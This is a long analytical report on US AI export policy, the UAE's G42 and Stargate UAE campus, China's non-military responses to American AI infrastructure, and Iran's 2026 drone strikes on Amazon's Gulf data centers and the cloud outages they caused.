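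A group that Commerce selects may get priority in license reviews, introductions to foreign governments and referrals for federal financing, but it is not guaranteed a license, a loan or a customer. Industry submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that Commerce chose 33 groups, led by 19 different companies, in November 2026. By then Commerce had renamed the program "American SI Exports," for "Super Intelligence." A second route opened on November 30 for groups that form around a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

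The largest change for the Gulf came on July 10, 2026, with the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles, and grouped it with Washington's closest export-control partners. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this upgrade does not by itself exempt AI chips from licensing. The exemption comes from a separate list of approved recipients, which covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud arm Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE, including state-owned corporations not on the list, still needs a license for advanced chips.

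The rule praises the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and lobbied the White House for better treatment after the war began, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Critics in Congress suspect another motive. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had started. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

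G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027. If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it, but the rule doesn't define that phrase. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and could not tell whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. The deadline may just let Washington reconsider the exemption if chips start reaching China. It could also be leverage in wider talks about Emirati investment, or a step toward an American stake in G42.

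American ownership would make G42's data centers much more like an American cloud region. G42 markets "sovereign AI," one of its main products, by promising governments in the Middle East and Africa that they can rent computing without giving up legal and political control over it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would fatally compromise that offer, since its point is that American law does not apply.

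Washington has tightened the rules elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to foreign data centers that could supply large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries. The same rule extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Washington now allows free sales to operators it has approved and watches the others more closely.

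### Stargate UAE

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse Stargate UAE with the 5-gigawatt campus. Stargate UAE is the first phase of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 reportedly owns and funds it, and its subsidiary Khazna is in charge of construction. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate it. The later phases of the campus are still only planned.

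EnterpriseAM puts the cost of the first phase at about $30 billion. In January 2026, the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave a figure of more than $30 billion, up from an initial forecast of about $20 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to all 5 gigawatts, which can't be right if the figure includes the chips. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt for servers and infrastructure, which would put the full campus at $250 billion or more. Even for 1 gigawatt, $30 billion looks low, and it may leave out some of the chips.

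Chavez expected the first phase to hold about 100,000 GB300s. At two kilowatts each, these would need about 200 megawatts, which is a fifth of the planned gigawatt and equal to the portion due in 2026. The approval G42 received in November 2025 would have covered only about a third of them. Since July, G42 and its American partners have been able to import the rest without a license.

The UAE promised to cut technology ties with China, but the published terms do not oblige the whole country to stop buying Chinese technology. In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE agreed to align its national security regulations with America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. G42 did most of the actual cutting of ties by removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez describes both as voluntary steps beyond what G42's agreement with Microsoft required.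 He expected American licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel from the new sites.

Construction has continued through the war. The ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, an executive at Khazna, the builder, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Khazna has since told Bloomberg that the first 200 megawatts will be ready in the last quarter of the year. These are Khazna's own accounts, and The National wrote in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

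The tenant is less certain. Officials said in 2025 that OpenAI would be the first and planned to take 20% of the campus, or as much power as the whole first phase. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to a copy of the article in Hindustan Times. OpenAI did not comment. Its November partnership with ADNOC and G42 suggests that relations are still good, but that deal covers software and does not commit OpenAI to renting a building. G42 could offer the space to another American company, but it would have to find one willing to put its equipment there during a war.

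The UAE is considering a revision that would spread the later phases over several sites but leave the first phase, which Iran has named as a target, where it is.

### Should American companies build in the Gulf?

Supporters of building AI data centers in the Gulf usually cite electricity first. About 2,300 gigawatts of projects, most of them power plants and batteries, are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for power. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National considers this coordination harder for competitors to copy than the energy supply.

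But the UAE does not have all this power to spare. At full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do today, and the full campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of current national consumption. The country is building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. Together these would meet well under half of the campus's demand.

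Soliman adds an argument from geography. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. The difference matters for live voice conversation or for software that makes hundreds of requests in a row, but much less for a written answer that takes a chatbot ten seconds to produce.

The Gulf's other big attraction is capital. Its sovereign funds will pay $30–50 billion for a gigawatt of compute and wait decades for a return, and Soliman argues that such investors don't leave because a drone strike succeeds. He compares the Gulf to Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under constant threat from China. The comparison fits the Gulf governments better than their American partners, because Taiwan's chipmakers were building in their own country and Microsoft and OpenAI can choose another one. Soliman acknowledges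 that the American companies answer to shareholders and tolerate less risk.

Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, told The Wall Street Journal that the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head." Companies' behavior has been mixed so far. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but Tahir Gok, a data center consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new commitments.

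**Exposure to attack.** Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, raised this objection in June 2025, nine months before the Amazon strikes. He said anyone who wanted to put America's largest data centers within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles had not done their homework, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025), a Polish news report. He wanted Congress to make the companies pay $3 billion a year toward defending the sites. The White House replied that Trump was fully committed to the deals, but it did not address the danger.

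Soliman reports that by early May 2026, defenses had stopped about 94–95% of the missiles and drones that Iran launched in the war, and he concludes that defending data centers is feasible. But the rest made about 400 hits, and only a few were enough to put Amazon's sites out of service for months. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who opposed building in the Gulf before the war, told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets" and that protecting them is possible but expensive. Spending on air defense also reduces the savings from cheap power.

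**Dependence.** In May 2025, Democratic senators Mark Warner and Jeanne Shaheen warned that the United States could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and once depended on the Middle East for oil. Winter-Levy makes a similar argument. The administration can point to the UAE's promise to finance equally large data centers in America. The scale is also modest for now. All 5 gigawatts would equal about 9% of the power capacity of America's own data centers, and the first phase would equal less than 2%.

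A single company could still become much more dependent than the country as a whole if it relied on one campus to train its next model. Gulf investment also creates dependence. The UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Chavez warns that Gulf funding could pull American companies, and even export decisions, toward Gulf priorities. EnterpriseAM also sees these investments as giving the UAE leverage in the dispute over G42's ownership.

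**Leakage to China.** Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted that it was unclear who would be able to use the chips when the two governments announced the campus. The House committee on China called the plans a loophole that the Chinese Communist Party could exploit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that the agreement had strong guarantees against diversion, and the July rule mentions an American export-control officer stationed in the UAE. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data center secure.

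Since Chinese companies already rent a lot of compute from clouds abroad, screening customers probably matters more than physically guarding the chips. Chavez describes a slower problem he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building, until the site is far larger than the one American officials reviewed. The July rule makes drift more likely at G42, because new chips no longer need a license that would prompt a review.

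The US government's own decision to allow H200 sales to China weakens the objection somewhat. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. But the GB300s in the Gulf are considerably more powerful than H200s.

One argument for building AI data centers abroad is that it keeps partners on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that the United States could lose the technology race if it did not expand into the Gulf. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the deals aligned the Gulf's economic powers with the United States instead of China. Al Otaiba says the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging.

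This argument assumes that the Gulf states would otherwise have turned to China, which is doubtful for a project as large as Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts would have about three times as much compute as Huawei's campus at Horinger, and Huawei can't make enough chips for China itself. The UAE therefore needs American chips more than the administration's warnings imply, which should have let Washington ask for more in return. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make a related criticism in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that the administration should use the export program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The fear of losing customers to China is more reasonable for countries that want a few thousand chips, which a Chinese supplier could provide.

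## How China and other rivals respond without force

China has responded to American AI without force in four main ways. It is replacing American chips with its own, offering Chinese technology to other countries, and restricting exports of materials that data centers need. Chinese companies and agencies also use covert means, from smuggling chips to breaking into networks. Most of this is a response to American AI in general and would probably have happened even if no American company had built data centers in the Gulf. The main exceptions are Huawei's bids for foreign governments' data centers and Chinese companies' use of American chips in Southeast Asia. Only the restrictions on materials have measurably slowed American suppliers.

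Other rivals have fewer options than China. Russia can't get enough advanced chips for itself, let alone supply them to anyone else. Iran has no AI technology to export and relies on threats, which may discourage investors in the Gulf.

### Beijing's account and Washington's

Beijing describes American export controls as containment. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. "Long-arm jurisdiction" here means applying US law to dealings between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised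 countermeasures if the United States persists.

Beijing also appeals to countries with little AI of their own. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere violated American export controls, but soon softened this to a warning about the risks. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the guidance was still discriminatory and that "tripping others won't make you run faster," according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that the ministry also said the guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop AI, and warned that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law.

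US officials describe the controls as a security measure. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the Commerce Department said the November rule brings chip rentals into line with existing limits on chip shipments, and that it still supports legitimate commercial use of American technology worldwide. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closes loopholes that China has exploited for years.

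China and the United States each do some of what they condemn. In October 2025 China announced export controls on any technology in which Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Those controls would also have been long-arm jurisdiction. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data cited in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The chips were less powerful than Nvidia's best, but approving so many is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese access to American compute is a grave danger.

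### Replacing American chips

Beijing promotes Chinese chips partly by limiting purchases of foreign ones. In November 2025, Chinese officials told data centers built with state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Most Chinese data centers have received some state funding, but it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide.

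In January 2026, China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to special cases such as university research. Chinese companies had already ordered about two million H200s for the year, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). But that same month the government approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That was about a fifth of the total ordered. Beijing seems to want enough American chips to keep its AI developers competitive, but not so many that Chinese chipmakers lose their customers.

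Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Its market share fell to 34%, while Huawei shipped 572,000 chips and took 28%. Nvidia's position is much weaker than it was, but it has not lost the whole Chinese market, contrary to a claim that circulated in late 2025. The shares are based on the number of chips, not computing power, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted.

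Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips but increasingly run the finished models on domestic ones, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. DeepSeek, for example, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

American controls and Chinese import limits both reduce Nvidia's sales, so the IDC figures can't show how much of the fall Beijing caused. China is replacing Nvidia chips with domestic ones in response to controls on sales to China, and this would make sense for Beijing even if American companies had no data centers abroad. It has cost Nvidia revenue, but there is little sign that it has slowed American projects. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of the chips China rejects to other buyers, including some in the Gulf.

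### Offers to other countries

In August 2026, Huawei bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that Huawei offered 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training models and 600 more chips for running them, all within twelve months. If Egypt accepts, this would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced AI chips. The US State Department quickly began assembling a rival bid with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

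Egypt has dealt with both the Chinese and the Americans. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo in September, the two governments signed a declaration on cooperation in AI, data centers and semiconductors. Meanwhile, Egyptian officials were meeting an American alliance of data center developers, according to *El frente secreto de la IA*, a report by the Argentine news site elDiarioAR. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) describes a rival offer from Washington, but elDiarioAR found no public record of a formal offer to Egypt.

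The bid was small. An Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so 2,008 of them would match roughly 1,000 H100s. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should provide about 240 times as much computing power.

Malaysia may become a customer too. In September its government was leaning toward Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a $494 million program to give the country more control over its data, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. It would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. A person familiar with the discussions said the government regarded the choice as purely commercial.

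Huawei's main problem abroad is a shortage of chips to sell. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not even meet demand in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei supplies limited volumes to a few countries where demand is especially strong.

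These bids compete with American AI infrastructure abroad, but they have not visibly slowed it. In Egypt, Huawei's offer prompted Washington to prepare one of its own. A host government can use even a small bid to ask the Americans for better terms.

China has had more success exporting software, in the form of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so a shortage of Chinese chips does not limit how many people can get these models.

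According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of the tokens that American customers requested in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This is only a rough guide to the whole market, because OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that run a downloaded model themselves and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

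On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into this trend. They examined three companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.
- Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

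All three told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

The chairmen argued that Beijing is using government support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also proposed a national program to develop American open-weight models with publicly funded compute. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops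 its own models.

Uren supports the proposal for American open-weight models but finds the chairmen vague about the security danger. They warned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, but he thinks the same is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren thinks the larger risk is that American companies will lose because Chinese models are good enough and much cheaper.

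Open-weight models compete more with American AI developers than with data center owners. A company can run Kimi on Nvidia chips in Virginia or Abu Dhabi, and it pays the owner of those chips whichever model it uses. Cheap Chinese models could still reduce American data center construction if they took so much revenue from companies such as OpenAI that those companies could no longer afford new campuses. There is no clear evidence that this has happened, and using Chinese models also adds to demand for chips.

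### Restricting materials

The strongest evidence that China has slowed American companies involves indium phosphide, a compound used in lasers and other optical parts. Large AI data centers increasingly connect their chips with light instead of electrical signals in copper wire, and this technology has no substitute for indium phosphide. China produces about 70% of the world's indium and has required licenses to export indium phosphide since February 2025.

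The American company AXT is the world's second-largest maker of indium phosphide substrates, the wafers on which other companies build optical chips. It makes most of them in China. Its Chinese subsidiary did not receive an export permit until June 2025 and still had a large backlog of orders a year later (Chen and Mo, 2026, *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*). The average price of a six-inch wafer has risen from about $1,400 to $5,000. Jim Anderson, the chief executive of AXT's customer Coherent, joined President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 partly to complain about the delays.

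High demand also contributes to the shortage. The optical company Lumentum said in July that its factories were shipping over 30% less than customers wanted, even though it was expanding quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*. A new substrate plant usually takes two or three years to start production, so a shortage would probably have occurred even without the licenses. Sumitomo, AXT's Japanese competitor, told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production.

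Chen and Mo describe delays and backlogs at suppliers but do not name a data center that opened late as a result. China's leverage may also shrink, because Coherent is doubling its wafer production in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027.

China controls several other materials that data centers or their suppliers use, such as germanium for optical fiber and rare earth magnets for hard drives.

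| Material | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | Ban on exports to the United States, December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027, but licensing and a ban on US military use remain |
| Indium phosphide | Export license, February 2025 | In force |
| Seven rare earths | Export license, April 2025 | In force |
| More rare earths, and foreign goods containing them | Wider controls, October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
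| Indium metal | No formal control, but closer customs checks in 2026 | Reuters had found no blocked shipments as of June |

The suspensions are part of a trade truce. Under a tacit understanding, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). American officials had already complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly when the November 16 rule came out, and Beijing saw the rule as breaking Washington's side of the understanding.

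China did not immediately retaliate by restricting mineral exports. On November 24 it extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted that the extension lasts only two months and that the general licensing system remains in place. The short extension lets Beijing restore the ban soon if talks fail.

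None of these measures specifically targets American data centers abroad. The suspended ban applied to exports to the United States, and a shortage of optical parts affects a campus in Texas as much as one in Abu Dhabi. Licensing could let China be more selective, because officials can ask who will use a shipment. In 2026, Chinese customs asked a European buyer of indium metal for this information for the first time, according to Reuters' *China tightens indium metal's export scrutiny as AI demand increases*. In principle, Beijing could use such information to delay parts for a particular Gulf project, but there is no public evidence that it has.

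### Renting and smuggling American chips

Chinese companies have mostly responded to American chips in Southeast Asia by paying to use them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the cost of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion. At about 2.3 H100-equivalents per B200, ByteDance would have roughly as much compute there as Huawei's whole Horinger campus. This was legal at the time, and Nvidia said the export rules allowed such clouds "by design."

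The Institute for Progress estimated in October that overseas data centers would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of this capacity is in Southeast Asia. Chinese demand has helped pay for the construction of overseas data centers that use American chips.

The November rule is meant to end this by requiring licenses once a foreign data center provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips. ByteDance's plan in Malaysia was on the order of a hundred times larger. Analysts expect investment in Malaysia and Thailand to slow while companies wait to learn how the licensing will work, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. If they are right, the U.S.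 rule will delay data centers there more than any Chinese effort to do so. The rule also has gaps, since Chinese companies can still, for example, lease data centers in the United States.

Smugglers move the chips themselves into China. The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) that had gone to China from data centers in Southeast Asia. In March 2026, US prosecutors brought smuggling charges against three people associated with the server maker Super Micro. The Institute for Progress expects smuggled chips to provide about 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, far less than renting.

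In November 2026, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials had spent more than two years investigating whether it was diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that US authorities suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China rejects the report. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, said the controversy had prompted the new rule.

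Smuggling is probably not Chinese state policy. Thubron reports that Beijing has ordered companies to stop smuggling restricted chips, which fits its effort to make them buy Chinese ones. Smugglers take advantage of American chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia is easier to divert than one in Virginia. Smuggling weakens the American lead without stopping any American project.

### Distillation

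A developer distills a stronger model by sending it many questions, collecting the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The House committees acknowledge that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can be legitimate, as Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports. They object mainly to Chinese developers who use fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to get around access controls or break an American company's terms of service. They also worry that the copied models lack the originals' safety protections.

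In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is a standard technique, but this defense does not address the fraudulent accounts. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A good test would be to compare similar models trained with and without outputs from American models, but developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to do this.

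A developer can distill an American model wherever the model's servers are, so distillation is a response to American AI in general. It may reduce what an American company earns from an expensive new model, but it does not delay the data center that runs the model.

### Cyber access and influence campaigns

In May 2023 the US government warned of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that had broken into utility and transportation networks in the United States and Guam. In October 2024 it announced that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into major American telecommunications companies. China denies responsibility for such attacks. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) cites both campaigns as evidence that China has moved beyond espionage and is preparing to disrupt American systems in a conflict.

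This preparation, called pre-positioning, means gaining access to a network in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. Data centers depend on power and telecommunications companies, so pre-positioning in those companies' networks could let China shut down some data centers without a missile strike. But the known targets were general infrastructure, and neither campaign is known to have delayed an AI project or targeted American data centers in a host state.

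Influence campaigns have targeted data centers. In June 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts whose operators had posed as Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. The operators had used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips, and accounts that were likely fake then posted them on X. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Most posts received little or no response.

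The Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research but opposed groundless attacks on China, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). In Global Times' *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*, Chinese analysts accused OpenAI of looking for a scapegoat for America's strained power grid. OpenAI has an interest in portraying opposition to data centers as foreign, so its finding that the campaign had almost no effect is more credible. Darren Linvill, who tracks influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team hadn't found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort.

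There is no good evidence that China caused any of the local opposition that has blocked American projects. A more successful campaign might hurt Beijing's interests abroad by pushing more American companies toward the Gulf.

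## Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March, April and July 2026. The strikes interrupted banks and businesses in the UAE, helped shut down Amazon's entire cloud region in Bahrain and caused some customers to lose their data. There is no public evidence that the strikes disrupted American or Israeli military operations. Iranian officials have since threatened other data centers, the cables that connect them and anyone who pays for new data centers.

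### The March strikes

The first drone hit an Amazon data center in the UAE on the afternoon of March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began the war. It started a fire. While putting it out, firefighters shut off both the main power and the backup generators, which are meant to keep a data center running when the public grid fails. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to its status updates, which IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces. The water used to put out the fires damaged more equipment.

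At first the design worked, and the region's other two availability zones kept running. AWS said the fire had not affected customers who ran their software in more than one zone. But at about 10 a.m. the next day, while the first zone was still down, a second zone lost power. Amazon's Bahrain region began to have trouble within minutes, according to the AWS updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

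Published accounts disagree about the timing. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, puts the drone strikes on both UAE sites before sunrise on March 1. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* dates the strikes on the second UAE site and the Bahrain site to March 2. Time zones probably explain most of the difference. AWS uses US Pacific time, which was 12 hours behind the UAE, so a strike listed at 4:30 a.m. in the company's updates happened at 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. The failures on the morning of March 2 in the Gulf occurred late in the evening of March 1 Pacific time.

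It is also unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site in March. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed its target. Iran's Fars News Agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guard, said the attack was deliberate, but Iran had an obvious reason to claim credit even if the damage was accidental.

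There is much less doubt that the strikes in the UAE were deliberate. Iran hit two separate Amazon sites there in less than a day, which is much harder to explain as an accident than a single stray hit would be. One stray hit would not be surprising, because Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the war, according to Hindustan Times. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran targeted the sites deliberately, since its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target.

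### Why losing two zones defeated the design

Amazon's main storage service, S3, can lose any one zone without losing access to files. In a simplified example of how this can work, a service splits a file into two halves, A and B. It stores A in the first zone, B in the second, and in the third a mathematical combination of the two, from which it can work out either half if it has the other. Any two zones are then enough to rebuild the file, but one is not, so losing a second zone makes the file unavailable. This method takes 1.5 times the file's size in storage, compared with three times for a full copy in every zone.

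Databases that do keep a full copy in each zone can also fail, because many of them accept a new entry only after a majority of the copies have confirmed it. This rule prevents conflicting records. If two of three zones go down, the remaining copy is not a majority, so the database can stop accepting payments even though that copy is undamaged.

In the UAE region, S3 worked normally after the first zone went down, but began failing to store and return files when the second did. DynamoDB, one of Amazon's main databases, also failed at a high rate. Many other Amazon services store their own data in S3 and DynamoDB, so they failed too. Servers already running in the third zone stayed up, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region, and the website they use to manage their accounts partly stopped working. This made it harder for customers to move out of the region, as AWS was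 advising them to do.

The strikes in the UAE were about 17 hours apart, although *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of the usual backups to simultaneous damage at several sites. An attacker can knock out two zones without hitting them simultaneously if the second strike lands before the first zone is repaired.

About 60 AWS services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists some of the companies that reported problems:

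- the banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank
- the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan
- Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app
- Snowflake, an American data management company

AWS at first badly underestimated how long recovery would take. On March 1 it expected restoring the first zone to take several hours. The next day it said at least a day, and on April 30 it said several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. In September more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each.

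### Bahrain goes offline

AWS lost only one zone in Bahrain in March, and it began advising customers to move their work elsewhere. Iran attacked again on April 1. According to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026), missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, where AWS has equipment. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that controls most of its missiles, also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai.

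The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that a second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline. The April 1 strike is the most likely cause, though Amazon has declined to comment on individual attacks.

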